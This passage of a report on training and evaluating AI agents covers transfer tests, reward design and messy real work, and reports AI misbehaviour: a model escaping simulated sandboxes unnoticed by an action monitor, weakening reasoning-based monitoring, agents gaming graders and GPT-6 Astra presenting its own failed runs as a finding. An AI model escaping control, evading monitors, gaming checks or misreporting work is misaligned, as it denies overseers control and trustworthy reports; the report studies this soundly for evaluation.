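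Monitoring only the agent's actions also has limits. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused 64% of the time, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions.

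Training can make models harder to monitor through their written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with better pretraining can do more without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls measures of these abilities imperfect stand-ins for how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve. Punishing suspicious reasoning would probably make this worse because, like other penalties, it would favour whatever the monitor misses.

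For the sales agent, the developer should therefore have a monitor read the agent's reasoning but keep the monitor's verdict out of the reward. If the agent writes that an adjustment line will satisfy the check, the developer has found a hack with very little effort. Otherwise, the developer still needs the hidden grader and the log of actions to know whether the $6,000 came from the order records.

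## Testing whether the training transfers

Suppose the sales agent's pass rate has risen from 20% to 60%, and neither the hidden grader nor the action logs show any reward hacking. The agent may still have learned much more about one simulated office than about reconciling accounts. To find out, the developer has to test for transfer, which is improvement on tasks and graders that were not used in training. How much a good result proves depends on what the test still has in common with the training.

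### What held-out tasks share with training

The usual precaution is to hold some tasks back from training. If the agent trains on ten months of sales reports, a good score on the other two shows that it hasn't just memorised the totals. But the held-out months have the same tools, database layout, kinds of complication and grader as the training months. Suppose the program that builds the office always puts the correcting email last in the inbox. The agent can then copy the figure from the last email without checking it against anything. This works in every held-out month but fails in a company where the last email is about something else. Flaws in the grader carry over too. If it wrongly accepts "timing adjustments, $6,000" in the October task, it will also accept it in the held-out December task.

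*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a test on a held-out part of the training environment only as a check that the training pipeline works. A developer should still run this test first, because it takes few resources and an agent that fails it is unlikely to do better elsewhere.

### A ladder of tests

Stronger tests take away more of what the agent is used to:

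| What is new | Example for the sales agent | What success supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Two months kept out of training | The agent didn't memorise the answers | Habits that suit only this office |
| Tools | The same company with a different email program and database | The method doesn't depend on particular commands or formats | Familiar documents, policies and errors |
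| Domain | Reconciling a hospital's stock records, or repairing a program | The agent has learned working habits that are useful in other jobs | Skill at satisfying programmatic checks |
| Kind of grader | Accountants judge the report and memo | The work is better by a standard the agent never trained on | Tastes that the old and new graders share, such as a liking for long memos |

It helps to change one thing at a time. If the agent fails at a new hospital that also uses unfamiliar software, the developer can't tell which change caused the failure. The developer can change the grader at any level, so accountants could start by grading the two held-out months. It also helps to vary task length, since agents that do well on short tasks sometimes fail on longer ones.

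Every test also needs the untrained model as a baseline, run with the same scaffold and number of attempts. A 40% pass rate at the hospital doesn't show transfer if the model scored 42% before training. The test must also have enough tasks to detect a real difference. When pass rates are near 50%, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 7 points with 100 tasks and 2.5 points with 800. Running both models on the same tasks usually reduces the error somewhat, but many published transfer gains are between 3 and 10 points, which a small benchmark can't reliably distinguish from chance.

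### Five environments compared

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train small models in one of five environments at a time, then tested them in all five. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making items from recipes in a game) and BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world). The table gives average scores for the 7-billion-parameter model.

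| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, the model gained about 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others. Transfer to new tasks in the same environment was much stronger. Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised the score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. A developer who tested only within WebShop would have greatly overestimated the agent's general ability. The models trained on Endless Terminals also improved much more on the pipeline's own tasks than on human-written ones.

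Results also varied widely around the average, depending on the pair of environments. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points. The untrained agent tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, while the trained one searched for the key details. Training on BabyAI cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on that list, which WebShop doesn't provide.

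This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the same training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4 but lowered its ALFWorld score from 13.2 to 4.5. Training in BabyAI with the list hidden would test the explanation directly. Meanwhile, developers should be wary of conveniences that the agent won't have in real use, such as a tool in the simulated office that lists every cell still to be reconciled.

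### The Surge AI study

Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, a company that sells training data, built 430 long office tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars, files and web browsers. They removed 27 that relied on rate-limited outside services or didn't run consistently. Of the remaining 403, they used 363 for training and held back 40. A successful rollout typically took 30–40 turns. Programs graded the final state against several criteria per task, such as whether a file contained the right figures.

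The starting model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, rarely solved these tasks even in four attempts, so the team first gave it a warm start with supervised training. They had another open model, Kimi K2.6, attempt the training tasks, and kept 3,000 rollouts that scored above 0.9 as training data. They then ran reinforcement learning on the same 363 tasks, using a relative of GRPO that also compares rollouts within a group.

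The reward was the share of criteria met, g, with a minimum for effort when g was below one half:

e = 0.05 × min(calls, 6) + 0.05F + 0.05D

r = max(g, e) if g < 0.5, and r = g otherwise

Here F is 1 if the rollout ended normally, and D is 1 if the agent used more than three different tools. The effort floor e can't exceed 0.40, so a rollout that meets half the criteria always earns more than one that earns only the effort floor.

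The floor can hide differences between rollouts. If the sales agent makes six calls with four tools and ends normally, it earns 0.40 whether it meets none of ten criteria or four of them. If all eight rollouts in a group fall in this range, their rewards are identical and the agent learns nothing from the better ones. In a trial with four attempts per task, only 16.8% of tasks had a full pass, but 82.7% had at least one reward above zero. The second figure overstates how many tasks were useful, because the training method needs rewards that differ within a group. The team had also tried scoring successive portions of each rollout, but dropped this when the agent learned to optimise the portions instead of finishing the task.

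After one pass through the training tasks, the model had improved on every test:

| Test | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks across many applications) | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8% | 60.1% | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling tools) | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 |
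| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9% | 47.7% | 2.8 |

The largest external gain came on Toolathlon, the benchmark most like the training. Surge AI modelled its training tasks on Toolathlon and reused some of Toolathlon's tools, so the benchmark mainly tests transfer to new tasks and graders. SWE-Bench Pro is better evidence of transfer to a new domain, because the training included command-line work but no software engineering. The gain there was about 42 of 731 tasks, which is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of tasks. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2 was only two or three of 89 tasks. All five benchmarks rely mostly on programmatic checks, so the results provide little evidence about work that needs judgement.

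The team also compared the model's behaviour before and after training. In one Toolathlon task, the original model inverted the ratio for a shop's conversion rate and got rates above 100%, while the trained model worked out the order of events from the data. In a held-out library task, the original model made a partial list of 44 books, read back its own list and reported the catalogue as complete. The trained model compared two views of the workbook and confirmed that both contained the same 347 authors.

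Such examples can mislead, because the team focused on tasks that the original model failed and the trained one passed. Counts over all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks avoid that problem, and they show three changes that weren't explicitly rewarded. The share of runs with a formal software test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. Repeated information fell from 22.5% to 14.3% of what the agent retrieved, and the average code change shrank from 416 added lines to 112.

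It is unclear whether reinforcement learning caused these changes. The model first imitated 3,000 rollouts by Kimi K2.6 and may have copied its habit of checking work. Testing the model on the same benchmarks after only this warm start would have separated the effects of the two stages. The effort floor may also explain some gains, since it rewarded using tools and finishing normally. For example, an earlier evaluation found that the score on Toolathlon's office tasks rose from 0% to 16.5%, perhaps partly because the agent had started to complete its attempts.

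The results also come from a single training run, by a company with a commercial interest in showing that such data works. The team took the useful precaution of keeping external scores out of decisions about the reward, the training settings and when to stop, but it had considered Toolathlon scores when choosing the starting model and the teacher. A second pass over the same tasks brought no improvement, and performance fell further in the third, so a developer with a small collection should add new tasks before repeating old ones.

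### Corecraft: one detailed company

*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Surge AI study, trained an agent directly with GRPO and describes no warm start. The agent handled customer support for a simulated seller of computer parts. It had 23 tools and worked with more than 2,500 company records, including customers, orders and warranty policies. Experts wrote a rubric for each task, and an LLM judge rewarded the agent for the share of rubric items its final response satisfied.

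After one pass of training on 1,000 tasks, GLM 4.6 met every rubric item on 36.8% of 150 held-out tasks, up from 25.4%. It improved from 68.7% to 76.1% on the retail part of τ²-Bench, which is similar to the training tasks, and from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, which is much less similar. On BFCL's test of calling several tools at once, its score rose from 91.0% to 95.5%. The agent also became more consistent, solving 19 of Toolathlon's 108 tasks in all three runs, compared with 10 before training.

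Corecraft therefore makes it more plausible that reinforcement learning can produce transfer without a stronger model to copy, and it shows that training in a single company can help elsewhere. The team credits the variety of the tasks, the expert rubrics and the realistic workflows, but it didn't train on a simpler version of the company for comparison, so we can't tell whether any of these caused the transfer.

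The two Surge AI studies also use different graders. The Corecraft agent trained with a judge and then improved on tests scored by programs. For the sales agent, it matters more whether training on spreadsheets checked by programs would improve a memo that people have to judge.

### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

Studies of transfer usually change the type of prompt and the type of reward together, because mathematics problems come with exact checks and conversations come with reward models. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied them separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, with PPO and nearly identical settings in every run. Each run used 5,000 prompts, which were competition mathematics, web questions from many subjects, or open-ended chat requests. For mathematics and web questions, the reward came either from a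 verifier that compared the final answer with a known one or from a reward model that never saw the known answer. Chat requests have no known answer, so they always used the reward model.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 (mathematics) | AIME (harder mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
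| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Every kind of training improved mathematics and code results by a similar amount. The chat-trained model nearly matched the mathematics-trained one on MATH500, though it trailed on the harder AIME problems. The methods differed much more on the chat tests, which score how often a judge prefers the model's answer to another model's. Changing the reward on mathematics prompts made little difference to the chat scores. On web questions, the reward model added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, probably because answers to those questions can vary more in quality.

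The verifier-trained models improved a lot at conversation, from 4.3 to about 30 or 35 on AlpacaEval 2, but stayed far behind the chat-trained model. More checkable data doesn't seem to close the gap, since a model trained on 46 times as many web questions scored only 30.3.

Chat-trained models also wrote longer answers, which judges often favour. However, AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length, and the gap on Arena-Hard remained after a correction for length and formatting. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores but the same ranking. On AlpacaEval 2, the chat-trained model scored 21.9 and the verifier-trained ones scored 8.9 and 11.4. The pattern also held for an 8-billion-parameter model.

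Developers can combine the two kinds of training. A model trained on half mathematics and half chat, with the reward model grading both, scored 78.6 on MATH500 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval 2. A model trained first on mathematics with a verifier, then on chat with the reward model, got the best MATH500 score, 83.2, and scored 80.3 on Arena-Hard, but this took twice as much training.

### Why agents may be different

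Yin and colleagues studied single answers, not agents. A reward model can judge a mathematics answer partly by reading the reasoning in it. In the sales office, the evidence for the correct figure is in an email, so a report that gives $412,000 for the north looks as plausible as one that gives $421,000. A reward model that sees only the report can't tell which is right, so it can't replace the program that checks the totals.

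The gains in mathematics may also have come mostly from ability the model already had, since training on only about 1,000 chat prompts had raised its MATH500 score from 71.6 to 76.4. An agent, however, has to learn things its earlier training may not have covered, such as how a particular program responds to a malformed command and how to recover afterwards.

The answers were also much shorter, with at most 3,072 tokens, while successful rollouts in Surge AI's office tasks typically had 80,000 to 100,000. A small weakness in judgement or in the reward has many more chances to cause trouble in a rollout that long.

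The developer can run the same experiment in the sales office by training one agent on spreadsheets scored by programmatic checks, another on memos scored by a judge, and a third on both. The developer would then test all three agents on both jobs. Until someone does this with agents, it is safer to assume an agent needs training on both.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

A developer may also want to know whether a skill appears when training leaves it out. The Chinese company Moonshot faced this question with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it launched in October 2026 with plans to publish its weights by 4 November. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had risen steadily during training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general text used in an intermediate training stage and in the tasks used in reinforcement learning. It removed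 the material from both and kept ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The agent received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the software run code it chose. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin (2026) also reports both figures in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

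The released model therefore kept (81 − 33.3)/(90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 83% of the improvement over K3. The removal looks more effective when measured by failures, because the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But leaving out the obvious training material didn't stop the model from learning to find and exploit flaws. That requires reading unfamiliar code, forming a theory and testing it, all of which ordinary coding tasks can teach.

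The comparison with K3 can't show how much of the skill came from coding practice, because K3.1 Pro had much more training of every kind. Some security material may also have gotten past the filter, and both versions of K3.1 Pro start from K3, which already had some hacking ability. The 9.5-point difference between the two versions better measures what the removed material contributed, but Moonshot removed it from two training stages. Removing only the security tasks used in reinforcement learning would show how much those tasks contributed.

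### When training makes other skills worse

Training on one task can also worsen performance on another, which Luo and colleagues call interference. This can happen when the two tasks change the model's weights in conflicting ways. For example, a sales agent trained only on complete, unambiguous requests may become less likely to ask a question when a request is unclear.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models trained by reinforcement learning with their versions before that training. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the subjects used for training but fell by 3.19 points in other subjects. The results varied widely between models. A mathematics model gained 5.1 points in mathematics and 1.7 in other subjects, while a coding model gained 30.1 points in coding and lost 23.3 in other subjects.

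Because those 18 models differed in many ways, the team also trained three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a single area. Training on mathematics improved coding and vice versa, but neither reliably improved answers to legal, financial or medical questions. Training on such knowledge-based questions did improve mathematics and coding. Yin and colleagues likewise found that open-ended training carried over well to checkable work. They saw more benefit in the other direction than Hu and colleagues did, perhaps because their starting model hadn't yet learned to answer requests well, so almost any training improved its answers.

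An agent can train on many tasks without them interfering with each other. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports gains in every domain after reinforcement learning on hundreds of domains at once. Xi and colleagues found little forgetting when they trained an agent in one environment after another. An agent trained on WebShop and then TextCraft kept nearly the same WebShop score (86.3, compared with 86.5) and did slightly better at TextCraft than one trained only there.

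The choice and order of training environments still matter. Training on BabyAI before SearchQA gave scores 15.6 points higher on TextCraft and 10 points higher on ALFWorld than the reverse order. Adding BabyAI after TextCraft cut the score on WebShop, which neither stage had included, from 38.3 to 23.0. An environment where the agent learns a bad habit can therefore undo gains from an earlier one.

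An overall score can hide this kind of damage. In the Surge AI office study, the total BFCL-V4 score rose even though the scores on two of its parts, including the one on hallucination, fell slightly. The developer of the sales agent should therefore keep a fixed set of tasks unrelated to sales that the agent could do before training, such as summarising a contract, asking about an ambiguous request or refusing to share a salary list. The developer should score each kind of task separately after every stage of training. If one score drops, the developer can go back to the last good version and include that kind of task in the next round of training.

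## From clean training tasks to messy real work

Most of the benchmarks used to test transfer have complete instructions, reliable tools and a program that checks the result. Preparing a real sales report may involve none of these. *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues) criticizes most agent benchmarks for supplying ready-made tools and assuming clean inputs. An agent can therefore do well on many benchmarks and still struggle in an office where a figure is missing, the person who knows it is unavailable and the deadline has just changed.

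### Sixteen kinds of mess

METR's time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), lists 16 features that the researchers expected to be common in real work and hard for AI agents. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has.

| Feature | Example in the sales office |
|---|---|
| Real-life source | The task is the whole monthly report, not a simplified piece of it |
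| Limited resource | The finance director will answer only one question |
| Hard to reset | The agent can't put the records back as they were |
| Irreversible mistakes are likely early on | The agent may overwrite the only copy of a file |
| Changing environment | Orders keep arriving while the agent works |
| Unclear cause and effect | A total changes, and either the agent or a colleague may have caused it |
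| Scoring is not purely automatic | A manager reads the memo |
| Unstated requirements for a useful result | The totals are right, but nobody could reuse the spreadsheet next month |
| Scoring is not fully explained | The agent doesn't know whether speed or completeness matters more |
| Opponents exploit mistakes | A supplier raises its price after the agent reveals the budget |
| No way to check the answer | No tool confirms the totals |
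| Real-time coordination | Five offices revise their figures while the agent adds them up |
| Self-modification | The agent has to write itself a new tool |
| Self-improvement | The agent has to become better at a wide range of tasks |
| Information seeking | The agent needs facts it couldn't have known beforehand |
| Novel situation | The company changed currency in the middle of the month |

The clean sales report would score about 3, because it comes from real life, requires searching for information and provides no way to check the answer. METR's longer tasks averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

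Models from 2023 to early 2025 did worse on messier tasks. After controlling for task length, success rates were about 8 percentage points lower for each additional point of messiness. But performance improved at a similar rate on cleaner and messier tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025.

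These results are limited because even the messier half of the suite was fairly clean. A program could score every task, and no task involved working with another autonomous agent. Kwa and colleagues also chose the features partly because they expected models to find them difficult, which probably exaggerates the effect of messiness.

It is also hard to guess which kinds of mess will trouble an agent. In one task, the agent had to find a fact in a folder of research papers. The METR team made the task messier by replacing the file names with meaningless ones and no longer naming the report in the instruction. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original instruction mentioned the "AR report", while the document was called the "ARA report". In the logs, o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. A clue that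 helps people can therefore mislead an agent, though with only about a hundred runs, chance could account for much of the difference in o1's success rate.

The list of 16 features leaves out familiarity with the workplace, which can matter more than any of them. When METR gave outside contractors real problems from one of its code repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Someone who has compiled the sales report for two years knows which office forgets to subtract returns, but an agent starts each report without that knowledge unless the company provides it.

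### Working code that nobody could use as it stood

Automatic scoring can miss parts of real work that the tests don't check. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The projects' developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. Researchers then reviewed 15 of the code changes by hand and found none that the project could accept without substantial extra work.

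| Problem found by hand | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to maintain | 64% | 50% |

The developers' tests checked what the code did, but a project also needs code that others can understand and maintain. Each of the five faults was fairly easy to fix, but every change had at least three of them. Even a much better agent that met each of four requirements 80% of the time, independently, would meet all four only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time.

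The work was still useful. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work took. That estimate is rough because it rests on four changes and the reviewers weren't the projects' developers. Both projects also have unusually high standards.

METR made a larger comparison in March 2026, using code that various agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers of the projects reviewed the code and would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, a smaller gap than in the first study. The agents had no chance to respond to the reviewers' comments, as a human developer would.

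According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. By February 2026, METR had evidence that newer models made developers faster, but it could no longer measure the effect reliably, partly because some developers refused to do certain work without AI.

Passing the tests should be necessary but not sufficient for a good score. Xiaomi's method of multiplying test results by judged quality addresses most of the faults in the table, provided the judge's scores reflect the project's standards.

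### One change to a calendar task

A task can become messier while its grader stays the same. The company Turing built Calendar Gym, a simulated calendar service in which an agent schedules meetings and can see only part of other people's calendars. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) reports that agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the instruction gave each calendar's exact identifier, but about 40% of the time when the same tasks described the calendars in ordinary words.

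For example, "add the meeting to calendar C-4471" might become "put it on the design team's calendar". The agent now has to list the calendars, work out which one the user means and check that it has permission to change that calendar. The correct final state is the same, so the same program can check it. Hugging Face's *Calendar Environment* documentation describes a grader that runs database queries on the result.

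Errors in a few lookups are enough to explain a drop of this size. Suppose a task mentions three calendars and the agent identifies each one correctly 76% of the time. It will get all three right in 0.76³ ≈ 44% of attempts, which would reduce the original 90% to about 40%.

The real causes were probably more varied. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* reports that more than half of the failures came from badly formed tool calls, not from choosing the wrong tool. An agent can learn to write a date in the right format from ordinary clean tasks. A developer should therefore sort an agent's failures by cause before concluding that it can't handle ambiguity.

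### Making the sales report messy

The sales office example can be changed in the same controlled way. In the clean version, the agent has all five regional figures, and a program checks the totals against an answer key.

First, the developer removes the western office's email. The order database shows western sales of $318,000, but it doesn't yet include $7,000 of returns, so the true figure is $311,000. Nothing the agent can read contains that number. The grader should now accept either a cell marked as missing or $318,000 with a clear note that it is an estimate before returns. It should reject $318,000 without that note. It should flag $311,000 for inspection, because an agent that reports the true figure has either guessed or found a leak. A program can check the cell, and an LLM judge can check whether the memo explains the gap.

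Next, the developer adds a western sales manager who knows the figure and answers if the agent asks. The correct result now depends on whether the manager replied in that rollout. If so, the spreadsheet should contain $311,000, and if not, a marked gap is still correct. The grader therefore has to read the message log to choose the right answer key. It should also check that the agent asked the right person and didn't send the same question over and over.

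The manager's behaviour has to be the same in all eight copies of the task. Suppose the manager replies in four copies and ignores the agent in the other four, and the grader accepts only $311,000. GRPO would then give four rollouts an advantage of +1 and the other four −1, although every agent did the same sensible thing. Across tasks, the manager's behaviour should vary, with quick replies in some, late replies in others and occasionally a reply with the wrong month's figure.

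Finally, the deadline changes. At noon, management writes that the board will meet at 3 p.m. today instead of tomorrow morning. The western manager won't reply until 4 p.m. The environment now needs a clock that advances as the agent works, and someone has to decide how much reward a late but complete report should get.

| What the agent sends | What a program can establish | A manager's likely verdict |
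|---|---|---|
| At 2:50, a report with the western figure marked as missing | On time, one gap | Acceptable |
| At 2:50, a report with an unmarked estimate | On time, no gap | Unacceptable, because it misleads the board |
| At 4:10, a report with every figure confirmed | Late, complete | Too late to be useful |
| At 2:50, the report with the gap, and at 4:10 a complete one | On time, then complete | Best |

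A program can still check the times and figures, but people have to rank the results, and another company might prefer to delay the meeting. The developer should ask several managers to rank the results before training. If the managers disagree about which of two results is better, the grader should give both the same score.

Together, these changes raise the messiness score from about 3 to 7. They add a changing environment, coordination with another person, a trade-off the instruction doesn't explain and scoring that needs judgement. The developer should make the changes one at a time and keep the clean version of each task, so they can tell which change lowered the pass rate.

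### Real work in late 2026

Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. In November, Hong (2026) reported results for six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of general capability, but neither they nor the other four models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

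*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an October report on earlier models, gives more detail about why they fell short. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra satisfied 65% of the rubric items on average, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. The models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 crammed too much into it despite having many examples to follow.

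The test has only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and it loses tasks as AI becomes able to do them. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The score on the remaining tasks therefore understates how much of the original work AI can do.

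AI agents have improved rapidly at paid freelance work, though from a low level. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes the Remote Labor Index, which contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total. People compare the agent's work with a paid professional's and count a project as automated only if the agent's is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 automated 15.8% of the projects, or about 38. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3%, and the best agent at the benchmark's release managed 2.5%. Better scaffolds account for some of the sixfold rise since then.

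Models also have plenty of room for improvement on other tests. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of professional work in 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, on which the best model scored 12% in early November. Models don't always do best in the fields where work is easy to check. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead later that month but did badly at software engineering.

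Agents still struggle with office work even when it can be scored cleanly. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* tests agents in small simulated companies and scores only the data the agents leave behind. GPT-6.2 Astra has the best human resources score, at 43%. Part of agents' shortfall in real offices may therefore come from ordinary mistakes that training on checkable tasks can still reduce.

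### Whether better environments will be enough

Companies that build environments tend to see the messiness of real work as something they haven't simulated yet. A developer can add simulated colleagues, changing deadlines and servers that fail. Mechanize argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning was where language models had been before GPT-3, when each model needed special training for a narrow task. GPT-3 could do many tasks because it had learned from a huge variety of text, and Mechanize expects a similar effect from a huge variety of environments. It proposed having agents recreate existing software, since the original program shows how the copy should behave.

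The transfer found in the Surge AI studies supports this view, and Calendar Gym shows that some mess is easy to add. But an agent copying software has a complete and stable specification, which messy work lacks. It could become excellent at copying without learning to ask what a manager wants. Mechanize also sells environments, so independent tests of its prediction would be more convincing.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agrees that better environments help, but doubts that they will bring a sudden jump. He argues that laboratories have been improving their environments all along, so the existing trend already includes those gains, and further improvement may be needed just to stay on it. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* reported that time horizons had begun to grow about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but predicted that growth would slow once reinforcement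 learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. If that share starts at 1%, a laboratory can increase it fiftyfold without a larger total budget, but only once.

A sudden fall in the cost of good environments would most threaten Greenblatt's argument. Language models can already generate tasks for a few dollars each, but many of those tasks are faulty. Greenblatt's view is compatible with a weaker version of Mechanize's, in which environments close the gap gradually.

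In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that agents should learn over long periods from the consequences of their own actions in the world. A person who scores an agent's plan in advance can reward only what they already recognise as good, whereas a measured result can show that an unfamiliar plan works. In the sales office, that result might be the number of figures management had to correct after the meeting. A simulated manager also behaves only in ways that its designer or language model can produce, while real managers forget, change their minds and contradict each other.

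Models have recently become better at learning from experience. Epoch AI has them play a complex board game repeatedly and measures whether they improve. The July issue of *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence of learning, but Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* has since found substantial improvement over ten games in Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2. This makes learning on the job more plausible, though a board game has fixed rules and a clear result. Management's corrections after a board meeting are a much poorer signal because they arrive late and may miss errors.

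Critics of METR's time-horizon graph argue that clean tests overstate how close AI is to doing real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls many of the tasks extremely unrealistic. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR, partly agrees, noting that anything a program can grade can also become a training environment. To avoid overstating real-world ability, an evaluator would have to build more realistic gradable tasks than the laboratories use, which is hard. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that other work may not have sped up as much.

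The critics are right about agents' current level of ability, as Epoch's workplace tests show. Their case is weaker if they mean that agents aren't getting better at real work, because scores on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the results, rose sixfold within a year.

### Evidence that would separate the positions

These views make different predictions, which a developer or laboratory could test with the same held-out jobs at real companies.

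| View | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Better environments will close the gap | An agent trained only in simulated messy offices keeps improving at real companies as the number of offices grows | Its scores keep rising in simulation but level off at real companies |
| Environments won't cause a sudden jump | Real-work results stay on their earlier trend after a large improvement in environments | Results rise far above the trend soon afterwards |
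| Agents need real experience | An agent that also learns from real jobs beats one given the same compute in simulation | The two agents perform equally well |
| Clean tests overstate progress | Clean scores rise while expert judgements of real work hardly change | Both rise together over several generations of models |

The most useful comparison would be between three copies of one model trained with the same compute, the first on additional clean tasks, the second on messy simulations, and the third on a mixture of simulations and records of real work. Experts would then judge the copies' work at companies that had supplied no training data, without knowing which copy had produced which result.

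Whether the gap between clean and messy tasks seems to be closing can depend on how it is measured. If an agent's success on calendar tasks rises from 90% to 99% with clean instructions and from 40% to 60% with messy ones, the gap shrinks from 50 percentage points to 39. But the agent used to fail 6 times as often with messy instructions as with clean ones, and now it fails 40 times as often. It is simpler to track success on messy work directly and ask whether it is high enough to be useful. METR notes that some work needs a success rate above 98% before automation is worthwhile.

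### The cost of learning on live work

Training on real work would expose an agent to messy conditions without anyone having to simulate them, but reinforcement learning needs a great deal of experience, including failures. Pu and colleagues used about 259,000 rollouts to train an agent on simulated apps. A company produces 12 monthly sales reports a year, so it would take about 21,600 companies a full year to produce that many real reports. The developer would also have to replace GRPO with a method that can learn from a single attempt at each task.

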